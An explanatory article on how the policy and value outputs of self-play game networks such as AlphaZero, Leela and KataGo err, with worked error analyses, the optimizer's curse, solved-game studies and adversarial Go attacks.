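Some of the improvement on puzzles comes from scoring checkmates by the rules rather than from better values. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, analyse a position in which White has mate in one, but Leela's policy gives the mate 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Such failures are rare. This network's policy missed mate in one in about 12 of 20,000 positions in Miłosz and colleagues' test. Most of lookahead's extra solutions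 must therefore come from longer combinations, where it relies on the value output to score a winning position highly before checkmate.

Work since May 2026 has concentrated on the policy or on search. Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned the new transformer's policy in August and gained at most about 17 Elo, much less than the 92 Elo from lookahead. They also advise against calling any of these players a grandmaster and settle on "master" instead. The evidence from games against people comes from fast online play and one five-game exhibition, and nobody has tested the networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments.

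### Does the value output judge moves better than the policy?

In all four self-play networks, lookahead beat the policy on puzzles and in games. But lookahead makes about 30 times as many evaluations as the policy and evaluates later positions, so these results don't show that the value head encodes more chess knowledge than the policy head.

Someone who has one network and time for 30 evaluations can reasonably ignore this distinction and use lookahead, but someone with a fixed amount of computing can't. In Monroe and colleagues' tournament, a better network improved play far more than extra evaluations of a worse one. The new transformer's policy was 206 Elo stronger than the older network's lookahead and used about one thirty-third of the arithmetic.

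An engine could also use its evaluations for a search. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network of 6.3 million parameters that played at 1,658 Elo with its policy alone and at 2,456 with 100 passes of search. The search added about 800 Elo but used roughly three times as much computation as lookahead would. Braun didn't test lookahead. A fairer comparison would be with a search that stops after 30 evaluations, but neither Ruoss and colleagues nor Monroe and colleagues included one.

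Puzzles also favour lookahead because they nearly always have a single winning move, so the value after the solution is usually far above the value after any other move. In puzzle OOaD1 the difference was almost 100 percentage points, and even a fairly inaccurate value output would have ranked the right move first. Ordinary positions often have several good moves with similar values, so a smaller error can change which move ranks first. But a policy fails a puzzle even if it ranks the solution a close second. Miłosz and colleagues found that the solution ranked second in 71 percent of the positions where the new transformer's policy chose the wrong move.

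Their experiments also show that a player can improve at puzzles while getting much worse at chess. They fine-tuned the same network on puzzle solutions, keeping the test puzzles out of the training data. Its policy then solved 96.8 percent of their 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9 percent. The new score is close to lookahead's on the smaller set. But the policy's rating fell by 258 Elo, and in 1,000 games against the original policy it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. Another of their fine-tuned networks solved 83.1 percent of the standard 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games to the original. Lookahead's puzzle scores alone would therefore be weak evidence that it plays better chess, but its ratings rose as well.

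Those ratings depend on the opponents. The largest 2024 network had a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 against other programs. Ratings against programs also change with the set of programs. The first version of the 2024 study had seven players instead of eleven and varied the openings differently. In that version, AlphaZero's policy had a rating of 1620 Elo, its lookahead 1853 and its search 2502. In the later version, the policy's rating was 157 points higher and the search's 32 points lower, although the network was the same. The gap between lookahead and search shrank from 649 points to 478.

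Braun found a similar effect by playing the same network against two settings of Stockfish. With 100 passes of search, the network rated 2,328 Elo against the weaker setting and 2,456 against the stronger one. The 128-point difference is as large as Leela's gain from lookahead in 2024. A comparison within one tournament is safer because both players face the same opponents. AlphaZero's gain from lookahead was fairly stable across the two versions of the study, at 233 and 215 Elo.

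Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela on Lichess, mostly against other programs, where its policy reached a rating of 2224 and its lookahead 2318. Lookahead again rated higher, but the gap of 94 points is somewhat smaller than in their own tournament. These ratings rest on only 37 and 46 games, respectively.

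## How value errors turn into wrong moves

An error in a value matters only if it changes which move scores highest. A network can misjudge the position after every legal move and still choose well. But if there are 30 legal moves, misjudging the position after one of them can lose the game, even if the other 29 values are almost perfect. This section explains when errors change the choice, first for a single move and then over a whole game.

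### A guarantee for a single move

Suppose the value of every position after a legal move is within ε of the truth. Let a be the best move and b the move that lookahead chooses. Write Q for a move's true value to the player making it and Q̂ for the estimate. Then

Q(b) ≥ Q̂(b) − ε ≥ Q̂(a) − ε ≥ Q(a) − 2ε

If each move's estimated value is within ε of its true value, the move lookahead chooses is at most 2ε worse than the best one. This is because lookahead chooses the move with the highest estimate, which may be up to ε too high, while the best move's estimate may be up to ε too low. If the best move leads every other move by more than 2ε, lookahead always chooses it.

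A loss close to 2ε requires the network to undervalue the best move and overvalue a worse one. Suppose ε is 0.05, the best move is worth 0.30, and another is worth 0.21. If the network scores them at 0.25 and 0.26, lookahead picks the worse move and loses 0.09.

Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described this way of choosing moves and pointed out that a machine with the exact value of every position (+1, 0 or −1) would play perfectly. A move that spoils a win or a draw lowers the exact value by at least 1, so by the 2ε argument, a machine whose value output always stayed within 0.49 of the exact value would never play such a move.

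Chess networks don't meet this standard, because ε has to cover the largest error, not the typical one. In puzzle OOaD1, Leela's value output gave Black a score of −0.73 before the queen sacrifice, although Black could force mate, an error of 1.73 on a scale from −1 to 1. The value output also predicts the result of imperfect play, so 0.4 may well be the right score for the attacker in a drawn position that is hard to defend. The guarantee is therefore of little practical use in chess, and it is more useful to ask how often errors of a typical size put moves in the wrong order.

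### Errors that every candidate shares

If a network scores every candidate 0.2 too high, the ranking doesn't change. Only the differences between the errors can reorder the moves.

Take two moves whose true values differ by 0.10. Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.10 (the "error spread" from here on), and that the two errors have a correlation ρ. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of

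σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

and lookahead gets the order wrong whenever that difference outweighs the true lead.

| Correlation between the errors | Spread of the difference | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 1.3% |

The network is equally inaccurate about each position in all three rows, but it makes about 18 times as many mistakes in the first row as in the last. A test that measures only the value output's average error would not detect this difference.

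The best-known case is the backgammon network described in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995), which learned by playing against itself. It estimated the expected points from the position after each legal play and chose the play with the highest estimate. Later versions looked one step further. Version 1.0 lost only 13 points in 51 games against three of the world's leading players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

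The network's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, while expert play often depends on much smaller differences. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) puts the typical difference between candidate plays at around 0.01 points. Tesauro's explanation for how the network could still choose good plays is that the candidates all result from small changes to the same position. The network therefore receives similar inputs for each one, so its estimates are all off by about the same amount and most of the error cancels when the plays are compared.

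The formula above shows how strongly the errors would have to be correlated to keep close plays in the right order. With an error spread of 0.10 and a lead of 0.01, independent errors give the wrong order 47 percent of the time, which is close to chance. A correlation of 0.9 only reduces that to 41 percent, and it takes 0.999 to reach 1.3 percent. Tesauro gives no figure for the correlation, so the article doesn't show how close TD-Gammon came to that level. It may not have needed to come very close, since choosing the worse of two plays that differ by 0.01 barely changes the expected result.

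There is also reason to expect value errors to cancel less in chess than in backgammon. Tesauro notes that because of the dice, a small change in a backgammon position changes the true chance of winning only slightly. In chess, the exact value is a win, draw or loss, and moving one pawn by one square can change it. Giving similar positions similar values helps a network when their true values are close, but when one position wins and the other loses, it understates the difference that lookahead uses to choose a move.

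### Thirty candidates instead of two

The discussion so far compares the best move with one alternative, but a chess position usually has about 30 legal moves. Each additional move is another chance for the value output to overestimate a worse move enough to rank it first.

Suppose the best move leads by twice the error spread and the errors are independent. Against one rival, it loses the comparison about 8 percent of the time. Lookahead chooses it 67 percent of the time against nine equally good rivals, and 49 percent against 29. All 29 comparisons use the same score for the best move, so if the network scores that move accurately or too high, this helps against every rival at once. Multiplying 29 separate 92 percent chances would wrongly treat the comparisons as independent and give just 9 percent. If the lead is four times the error spread, lookahead chooses the best move over 29 rivals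 96 percent of the time.

Lookahead usually does better than this in real positions, because most legal moves in chess are plainly bad and only a few rivals are close enough for an ordinary error to matter. Shared errors also help. If the errors of all 30 candidates have a correlation of 0.9, lookahead chooses the best move more than 99.9 percent of the time with the same lead of twice the error spread.

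Having many candidates also distorts the winning score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that when someone picks the option with the highest estimate, its true value is lower than the estimate on average, even if every individual estimate is unbiased. An option can come out on top because it is good or because its error is favourable, and the winner has usually had some of both. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. In the notation used above, b has the highest estimate and a has the highest true value, so

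Q̂(b) − Q(b) ≥ Q̂(a) − Q(a)

The right side is the error for the best move. If the estimates are unbiased, that error averages zero, so the error for the chosen move averages at least zero.

When options are equally good and their errors are independent, Smith and Winkler calculate that the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a passage from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook that puts the figure at about two for 30 options. In a quiet chess position with 30 equally good moves and an error standard deviation of 0.05, the top score would therefore be about 0.10 too high.

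The bias shrinks when the errors are positively correlated or when one option is clearly best. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time, and the chosen option's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With a spacing of three standard deviations, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper used a faulty simulation that put the bias in the first case at 0.22.

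An inflated top score is harmless in itself to a player who only wants a move, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a forecast of the result. It can also lead to worse moves when the network is less accurate about some candidates than others, because choosing the highest score then favours the moves with the noisiest scores. The same inflation occurs in systems that use a learned score to choose among a language model's answers.

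Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior expectation, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. As an invented example, suppose that moves in positions of some type are worth 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20. A quiet move scores 0.30 with an error spread of 0.05, and a sacrifice scores 0.40 with an error spread of 0.30. Each estimate keeps a fraction

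0.20² / (0.20² + error spread²)

of its distance from 0.10. The quiet move keeps 94 percent and ends at 0.29, while the sacrifice keeps 31 percent and ends at 0.19, so the preference reverses.

Ordinary lookahead can't apply this correction because AlphaZero and Leela don't output an estimate of how large their value errors are likely to be. Their win, draw and loss probabilities can't replace that estimate, because they describe uncertainty about the game's result rather than error in the value. For example, a 50 percent chance of a win and a 50 percent chance of a loss may be an accurate evaluation of a sharp position.

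### Positions in the middle of an exchange

In chess, scores tend to be noisiest in positions where captures or checks are still to come. In 1950, Shannon described an evaluation that mostly added up material, counting a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5 and a pawn as 1, with small adjustments for mobility and pawn structure. Shannon warned that such a formula works only in "relatively quiescent positions". If White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count taken between the two captures puts White a queen ahead.

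A program that stops its search at a fixed depth relies on the evaluation at that point and ignores what could happen one move later. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the resulting mistakes the horizon effect. Berliner's 1974 thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example for a search of depth one, or one-step lookahead. White can equalize the material only by taking a rook with the queen, so the program does this even though Black can then capture the queen.

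Searching further ahead moves the horizon without removing it. In another of Berliner's positions, Black threatens to trap a bishop. A program with a three-move horizon (counting each side's moves separately) finds that giving up a pawn delays the loss until just past that horizon, so it evaluates the bishop as safe. On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program searches for something else to give up. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a good position into a hopeless one. The effect can also make a program take a gain too early, because a larger one lies beyond the horizon.

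A learned value output is much better than a count of material, since it takes into account whose turn it is and is trained on how games end. It can learn that an attacked queen will be captured. In the puzzle OOaD1, Leela scored the position after the sacrifice as won for Black, even though White was about to take the queen. But the network has to judge the whole exchange in one evaluation, without playing through any captures, and sometimes it gets this wrong. One move earlier, its evaluation still heavily favoured White. If White had been choosing moves by one-step lookahead, the move that allowed Black's mate in two would have scored +0.73.

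Programmers who train evaluation networks for search engines often keep such positions out of the training data. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, did this for Chinese chess with an NNUE, the small, fast type of network that Stockfish uses. They dropped every position with a king in check, and any position whose evaluation changed by more than 60 centipawns after a search through the pending captures or by more than 70 after an ordinary search. They report that when unstable positions were left in, training sometimes failed to converge and the engine would sacrifice pieces for no reason, but they give no figures for this comparison. A developer posting as Sopel in the forum thread *Why NNUE trainer requires an online qsearch on each training position?* describes a simpler filter that checks whether the best move is a capture or the king is in check.

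Training only on quiet positions makes sense for an engine that plays through the captures before it uses the network to score a position. One-step lookahead doesn't play through captures. It scores the position after each legal move, even in the middle of an exchange, so a network trained only on quiet positions is a poor choice for it. AlphaZero and Leela at least train on every kind of position that occurs in their games.

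Value errors probably also cancel less when one of the moves being compared is an exchange. Two quiet moves lead to similar positions, so the network's errors on them are likely to be similar. A capture or a sacrifice leads to a position unlike the others, so its error is less similar to theirs. If that error is large and in the move's favour, lookahead will choose the move.

The traditional remedy is to look further in these positions. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes check and capture extensions, which search one level deeper after a check or capture. A lookahead player could use the same idea by also evaluating the opponent's replies to each such move, which would require roughly 30 more evaluations per move.

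Evidence from another game suggests that searching deeper filters out value errors. *PokaiTrainer* (2026), a study of a program for competitive Pokémon battles, tested several value networks on 33 positions near the end of a game for which exact search had established the range of correct values. The worst network's direct estimates fell outside that range 79 percent of the time, but even with that network, a short search always gave a value within the range. When the program solved only one step ahead, the solution's error rose with the network's own error, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.86.

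### Small errors over a whole game

A player has to choose again on every turn, so the 2ε losses can add up. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, put a limit on the total for tasks with a discount factor γ. This is a number below 1 that shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. If the value of every state is within ε of its true value under best play, a player who always takes the highest-scoring action loses at most

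2γε / (1 − γ)

compared with perfect play.

The proof extends the argument for a single move. Let L be the largest loss from any state. In the state with that loss, the next choice loses at most 2γε, with the error discounted by γ because the misjudged values are one step ahead. Later choices lose at most L, which is also discounted by one step. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ). For action values the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ), because an error in an action value isn't discounted.

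Actual losses can be far smaller, because reaching the bound takes the worst possible pair of errors at every choice.

The bound gives no guarantee for chess, though. It is 18ε when γ is 0.9 and 198ε when γ is 0.99, and it grows to infinity as γ approaches 1. AlphaZero's training doesn't discount slower wins, so γ equals 1 and the denominator is zero. Discounting keeps the total loss finite by making later mistakes matter less, but a blunder on move 60 of a chess game does as much harm as one on move 6. Singh and Yee say that the guarantee requires a discount factor not too close to 1. Their theorem also doesn't account for an opponent, although *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extends the analysis to worst-case tasks.

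Because a chess game must end, the total loss still has a cruder limit of 2εT over T of the player's own moves. Shannon put the length of a typical game at about 40 moves. With ε at only 0.025, the limit over 40 moves is 2, the full difference between a win and a loss.

Adding a discount would make the formula finite, but the player could still fail to win. With γ at 0.9 for each of the player's moves, a checkmate 30 moves away is worth about 0.04, so a player who never delivers it loses very little discounted reward. Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in discounted reward can hide a complete failure to reach the goal.

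A simple probability gives a better idea of what accuracy a player needs. If each move carries a 1 percent chance of a mistake that throws the game away, the chance of at least one such mistake in 40 moves is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33 percent

If value errors cause a wrong move 3 percent of the time, independently on each move, the player has a 70 percent chance of making at least one wrong move in 40. Keeping that chance to 5 percent would require an average of no more than about one wrong move in 780.

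The calculation assumes that every move is equally risky and that the opponent always punishes a mistake. In real games many moves are easy and some blunders go unnoticed, so the true figure for a given average error rate could be quite different. Still, the calculation is consistent with the record of Ruoss and colleagues' network, which lost most of its lost games against other programs through single blunders. It also helps explain how a player can do well on puzzles but less well in games. With a 1 percent error rate, a player fails about 3 percent of puzzles that require three moves, but makes a losing mistake in about a third of 40-move games.

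## When the value output is wrong

In the puzzles so far, the policy ranks a wrong move first, while the value output correctly favours the position after the solution. The reverse happens in the tic-tac-toe position where AlphaZero's policy picks an immediate win but its value output predicts a loss. In other positions both outputs are wrong, which is harder to catch because they don't contradict each other.

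Finding errors in the value output requires a reference more accurate than the network. Grupen and colleagues used solved games, where a program can compute the exact result of a position. They chose ordinary tic-tac-toe, tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board, and Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four.

### Perfect results with bad values

After training on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero with search drew against a perfect opponent. Grupen and colleagues compared its value output with the exact result of every legal position. They measured each error as the squared difference, which ranges from 0 to 4. In a drawn position the error can't exceed 1, so a larger error means the network favours the losing side. An error above 3.5 means a value of at least 0.87 in the wrong direction. The errors clustered at both levels, and about 4 percent of positions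 had an error above 3.

The largest errors were in positions that training had rarely or never visited. The program could still play perfectly because a player who makes no mistakes never reaches most legal positions. Tic-tac-toe games are also so short that a search of 25 passes often reaches the end, where the rules give the exact score.

Search also compensates for errors in the policy. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), a dissertation that covers the same experiments, reports that AlphaZero's results dropped considerably when it played without search by sampling moves from its policy. So the policy is not generally more reliable than the value, even in tic-tac-toe, though it is right in some positions where the value is wrong.

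One-step lookahead is especially vulnerable to these errors because the moves it compares include blunders that almost never occur in self-play, and the network has learned least about the positions that follow them.

The larger games have too many positions to check them all, so Grupen and colleagues searched for errors by making AlphaZero play badly. It played 100,000 games against itself, choosing the move with the lowest search probability after each search. This led to positions that it probably hadn't seen in training. The researchers kept every distinct endgame position in which the value's squared error was above 1.

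In Connect Four they collected 52,768 such positions, with an average squared error of 2.36, equivalent to valuing a won position at about −0.54. In 4×4 tic-tac-toe they collected 10,241, with an average of 2.63, and found large errors in each of three separately trained networks. The errors are easy to find, but it's unclear how common they are, because the paper doesn't report how many endgame positions the games reached. The averages are high partly because the selection removed every error below 1.

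Grupen and colleagues judged AlphaZero's play by its results, which is a lenient test. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared every move of 60 Connect Four self-play games with a perfect solver. AlphaZero matched the solver on 78.5 percent of moves, but every game contained a mistake, and the first usually came within the first two moves. It matched the solver in only 33 of 56 positions reached by random play (59 percent). The solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so some of these mistakes affected only the length of the game, but others gave up a winning position.

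### Measuring disagreement between the outputs

Written out, the first step of Grupen and colleagues' misalignment measure is a softmax of the values one move later:

q(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b)), summed over all legal moves b

Here v(a) is the value of the position after move a, from the point of view of the player choosing. The second step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the search probabilities p to q:

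D = Σ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a))

D is zero when the two lists of probabilities are identical. It grows when p puts weight on moves that have a low probability under q. D is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms.

The measure can be above zero even when both outputs are perfect, as the earlier example with 29 losing moves showed. With one winning move and eight losing ones, exact values give the winning move 48 percent and a perfect policy gives it 100 percent, so the divergence is −ln 0.48, or 0.73 nats.

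The table shows the measure's results for other combinations, all with nine legal moves. Every row except the last uses the position with one winning move.

| Policy | Values after each move | What is wrong | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on the winning move | Exact | Nothing | 0.73 |
| 48% on the winning move, 6.5% on each other move | Exact | The policy gives losing moves 52% | 0 |
| 11% on every move | 0 for every move | Neither output has any information | 0 |
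| 100% on a losing move | +1 for that move, −1 for the rest | Both outputs | 0.73 |
| 100% on the winning move | +1 for one losing move, −1 for the rest | The value | 2.73 |
| 100% on the quickest of nine winning moves | Exact (+1 for all) | Nothing | 2.20 |

The measure responds to a real conflict, since the fifth row scores 2 nats higher than the first. But it gives a perfect score to a network whose outputs carry no information about the position, and it can't distinguish two outputs that are both right from two that are both wrong. It also penalizes a policy that favors the fastest of several wins almost as heavily as a real conflict.

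Positions where every move wins occur in practice. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) describes AlphaZero playing Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In one position, a move wins immediately, but all the moves have values above 0.99, and AlphaZero picks one that prolongs the game. The softmax of such values is almost uniform, so a program that chooses evenly among the moves would score well on the measure, while one that always finishes the game would score badly.

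Dividing the values by a small number before the softmax would fix part of the problem, but the last row of the table would still score 2.20. With a divisor of 0.25, the lone winning move gets 99.7 percent of the probability, and the divergence for two perfect outputs falls below 0.003. In a solved game, it is more informative to count how often the policy and one-step lookahead choose different moves, and then check how much exact value each choice loses.

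### Training the outputs to agree

Grupen and colleagues propose a training method called VISA-VIS, which makes two changes to AlphaZero's self-play.

With the first change, Value-Informed Selection (VIS), the program samples its move from the softmax of one-step values instead of from the search probabilities on some randomly chosen turns. This makes the program more likely to play a bad move that the network overrates, and the result of the game then provides a label that corrects the error.

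However, the softmax is so flat that VIS also adds a lot of random play. In the position with one winning move and eight losing ones, it picks a losing move 52 percent of the time even if the values are perfect. Some of the benefit may come simply from visiting a wider range of positions. A drawback is that the value output learns the expected result of the games in its training data, which now contain more blunders.

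The second change, Value-Informed Symmetric Augmentation (VISA), uses board symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe position doesn't change its exact value, and swapping the noughts and crosses reverses the value for a given player. For each training position, VISA computes the network's value for several such transformed copies and stores the copy whose value differs most from the original's. If two mirror images get different values, at least one must be wrong, so VISA directs training towards known errors without a solver. Chess has fewer usable symmetries because pawns move in only one direction, so a rotated board isn't an equivalent position.

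In ordinary tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS reduced the share of positions with a squared error above 3 from about 4 percent to 0.6 percent, and cut the divergence by about half. According to the dissertation, the policy also played much better without search, though still not perfectly. This is good evidence that the method improves both outputs, since the value test covered every legal position.

For the larger games, Grupen and colleagues tested VISA-VIS on the positions that they had collected by forcing AlphaZero to play badly:

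| Game | Measure | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | Average squared value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | KL divergence | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four | Average squared value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four | KL divergence | 0.975 | 0.425 |

These improvements are probably smaller than they look. The positions were selected because AlphaZero got them badly wrong, so almost any other network would do better on them, including a second AlphaZero with partly different errors. A fairer test would also try AlphaZero on positions that VISA-VIS gets wrong.

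The remaining errors are also large. Every position in the set is a win or a loss, since a draw can't produce a squared error above 1. A network that always output 0 would therefore have an average error of 1.0 on this set, which is lower than VISA-VIS's in both games.

The divergence of 0.425 in Connect Four is hard to interpret. When only one move wins, perfect policy and value outputs still diverge by 0.59 with all seven columns open and by 0.34 with four. VISA-VIS could be close to the lowest divergence that a decisive and accurate player can reach, or it could have learned a less decisive policy.

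A network's value output can become more accurate while agreeing less with its policy. Grupen and colleagues trained another AlphaZero for tic-tac-toe whose games started from random positions, so that it saw the whole game. Its value output made almost no large errors. Yet VIS's divergence was over 60 percent lower than this network's, compared with about 50 percent lower than ordinary AlphaZero's, so the network with the most accurate values also had the highest divergence. The researchers interpret this as a remaining inconsistency between the network's outputs. The divergence measure may explain part of the result, because it gives a positive score even to perfect outputs.

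### Path consistency and a third output

Another approach is to make the values consistent with one another. If both players play perfectly, the exact value of the game never changes, since a won position stays won. The values along an optimal line should therefore all be equal from one player's point of view. Zhao, Tu and Xu (2022), in *Efficient Learning for AlphaZero via Path Consistency*, built this condition into the training of their program, PCZero, which encourages equal values along the moves already played and the lines the search has explored.

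Zhao and colleagues report that PCZero, using only 900,000 self-play games, won 94.1 percent of its games against the 2015 Computer Olympiad Hex champion, compared with 84.3 percent for AlphaZero. They also report improvements in Othello and Gomoku. These results show that the method produces a stronger player from limited data, but win rates don't measure whether the values became more accurate in rarely visited positions.

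The condition is only valid on an optimal line, and a program in training doesn't know which lines are optimal. If one of the moves was a blunder, the value should change at that point, so pulling the values together makes at least one of them worse. *Generalized Weighted Path Consistency for Mastering Atari Games*, a follow-up by the same researchers that extends the method to video games and adds weights, states that PCZero lacked theoretical support. The condition also doesn't ensure that the shared value is correct, since a line of lost positions satisfies it if they all have a value of 0.9. Bellman consistency has the same limitation.

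A network can also predict action values directly. Gao, Müller and Hayward (2018), in *Three-Head Neural Network Architecture for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, added a third output that predicts the result after each legal move. One-step lookahead then needs only one evaluation, instead of the roughly 30 it would otherwise need in chess. A search can use these predictions as the values of new positions until the network evaluates those positions.

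The difficulty is finding training labels, because a recorded game shows the result of only one move in each position. Gao and colleagues train the third output on the same games as the other two by using the relation between a position and the positions that follow it. With exact values on the scale from −1 to +1, that relation is

V(s) = max Q(s, a), over all legal moves a

If V(s) is −1, every legal move must lose, so the position's label also gives a label for every move. This works only if the position's label is right. If a player loses because of a later blunder, labeling every legal move in the earlier positions as losing extends the error to moves that nobody played.

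A third output gives a program another prediction to compare with the first two, but no new information about the game, because all three outputs learn from the same games.

### Nim, where neither output learns the rule

In Nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can tell exactly which positions are winning by writing each heap's size in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by always moving so that every column has an even number of 1s.

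Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, it learned the opening well, giving the winning first move a probability of 97.9 percent, but it did badly in other positions. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The policy gave a probability of 97.4 percent to taking eight, which loses.

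The value output correctly scored the position after that losing move at −0.99, but the search still hadn't found the winning move after more than four million passes. Zhou and Riis blame the policy's misplaced confidence, but the value appears to have been wrong too, judging by the visit counts. The search tried the winning move once in its first 65,536 passes and only about nine times in four million. If that first visit had returned a high value, the search would have gone straight back to the move, as in the invented two-move example earlier. The value output must therefore have scored the position after the winning move no better than the position after some losing move, so one-step lookahead would probably have failed as well.

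With seven heaps, the outputs contain almost no information. In the starting position, the policy spreads its probability nearly evenly over the 49 legal moves, and the value after each of its top moves is close to zero. The divergence between a nearly uniform policy and nearly equal values is close to zero, so these outputs would be almost perfectly aligned by Grupen and colleagues' measure.

Zhou and Riis also found that the value output had the correct sign in 90 percent of positions with five heaps, over 60 percent with six and about 50 percent with seven. The natural baseline is a network that always predicts a win. In the five-heap game, whatever the sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes for the fifth makes the position lost for the player to move. Only a tenth of all positions are therefore lost, so the baseline is also right 90 percent of the time. With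 seven heaps it is right about 94 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent that Zhou and Riis describe as equivalent to random guessing.

These baselines apply if the test positions were an unweighted sample, as the paper's description suggests. The network's self-play training data would not show the imbalance. The players alternate turns and one of them wins, so about half the positions in every game are labeled "won" and the rest "lost".

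Zhou and Riis trace the failure to parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. If one digit in a column is hidden, the other digits give no clue about whether the total is even. In chess, a player who can see most of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead. Neural networks tend to learn from partial clues like these, and Nim has few of them.

Two control experiments test this explanation. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced the network for five-heap Nim with lookup tables, which store a separate policy and value for each position and don't generalize. The table's policy was roughly 80 percent accurate, about twice as accurate as the network's, so self-play can find much of the strategy when the learner has enough memory. The table's value was about as accurate as the network's, so the experiment is stronger evidence about the policy than about the value.

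The second control was a version of Nim in which each player owns certain heaps and can take counters only from those. The network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. But that strategy is just to take one counter at a time, so this version is far easier in every respect, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of parity.

Correct labels from outside the self-play games can help. Kong and colleagues tested this in Chomp, where players take rectangular bites out of a board and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. Like Nim, it gives both players the same moves in every position. On a 10×11 board, ordinary AlphaZero matched a perfect solver on 47 percent of the moves tested. When the researchers added a training term that pushed the policy towards the solver's moves, the figure rose to 100 percent in games from the starting position, but it was only 83 percent in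 positions reached by random moves.

In Connect Four the same change raised the match rate only from 78.5 to 84.9 percent, and all 60 games still contained a mistake. The method also needs a solver during training, and chess has one only for small endgames.

The policy and value outputs can also both be wrong in chess. Zhou and Riis show a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish in which White can force mate in five moves, starting with a quiet rook move. Leela's policy gave that move 16.5 percent and a rook check 35.9 percent. The value output scored the check at 0.29 and the winning move at 0.27. One-step lookahead would also have rejected the winning move, and the agreement between the two outputs would have been misleading. Leela's search did not find the mate even after evaluating more than a million positions.

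### Ring-shaped groups in Go

The Nim network is weak overall, but the policy and value outputs can also be wrong together in Go programs that are far stronger than any human. In Go, players place stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when no empty point is left next to it. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns by self-play and has policy and value outputs like AlphaZero's.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, and it could use that copy's network when planning its moves. Its training took about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

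The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then capture all of it. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo's policy alone. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. The attacker isn't generally good at Go, since amateurs can beat it.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value output put its chance of winning above 99 percent, and this estimate often didn't change until one move before the capture. Until then, one-step lookahead would have had little information for avoiding the capture, because the value output didn't reflect the danger to the group. A long run of values above 99 percent also nearly satisfies path consistency, even though the positions had become lost well before the end.

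The attacker's own value predictions in these games were less confident than KataGo's and changed much more slowly. The attacker had trained on games decided by ring-shaped groups, and KataGo's self-play lacked such games.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside KataGo's network. They compared its internal activity on two nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with the ring broken by a single stone. The activity of a few channels in layer 26 differed greatly between the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. If the fault lies in the part of the network that the policy and value heads share, it affects both outputs.

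Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero, a Go program related to the chess project, and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Attempts to repair the Go programs

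In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its self-play games (0.08 percent) from positions with ring-shaped groups. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 games against a later network using 32 visits per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of its games against that network, even when the network used 4,096 visits per move.

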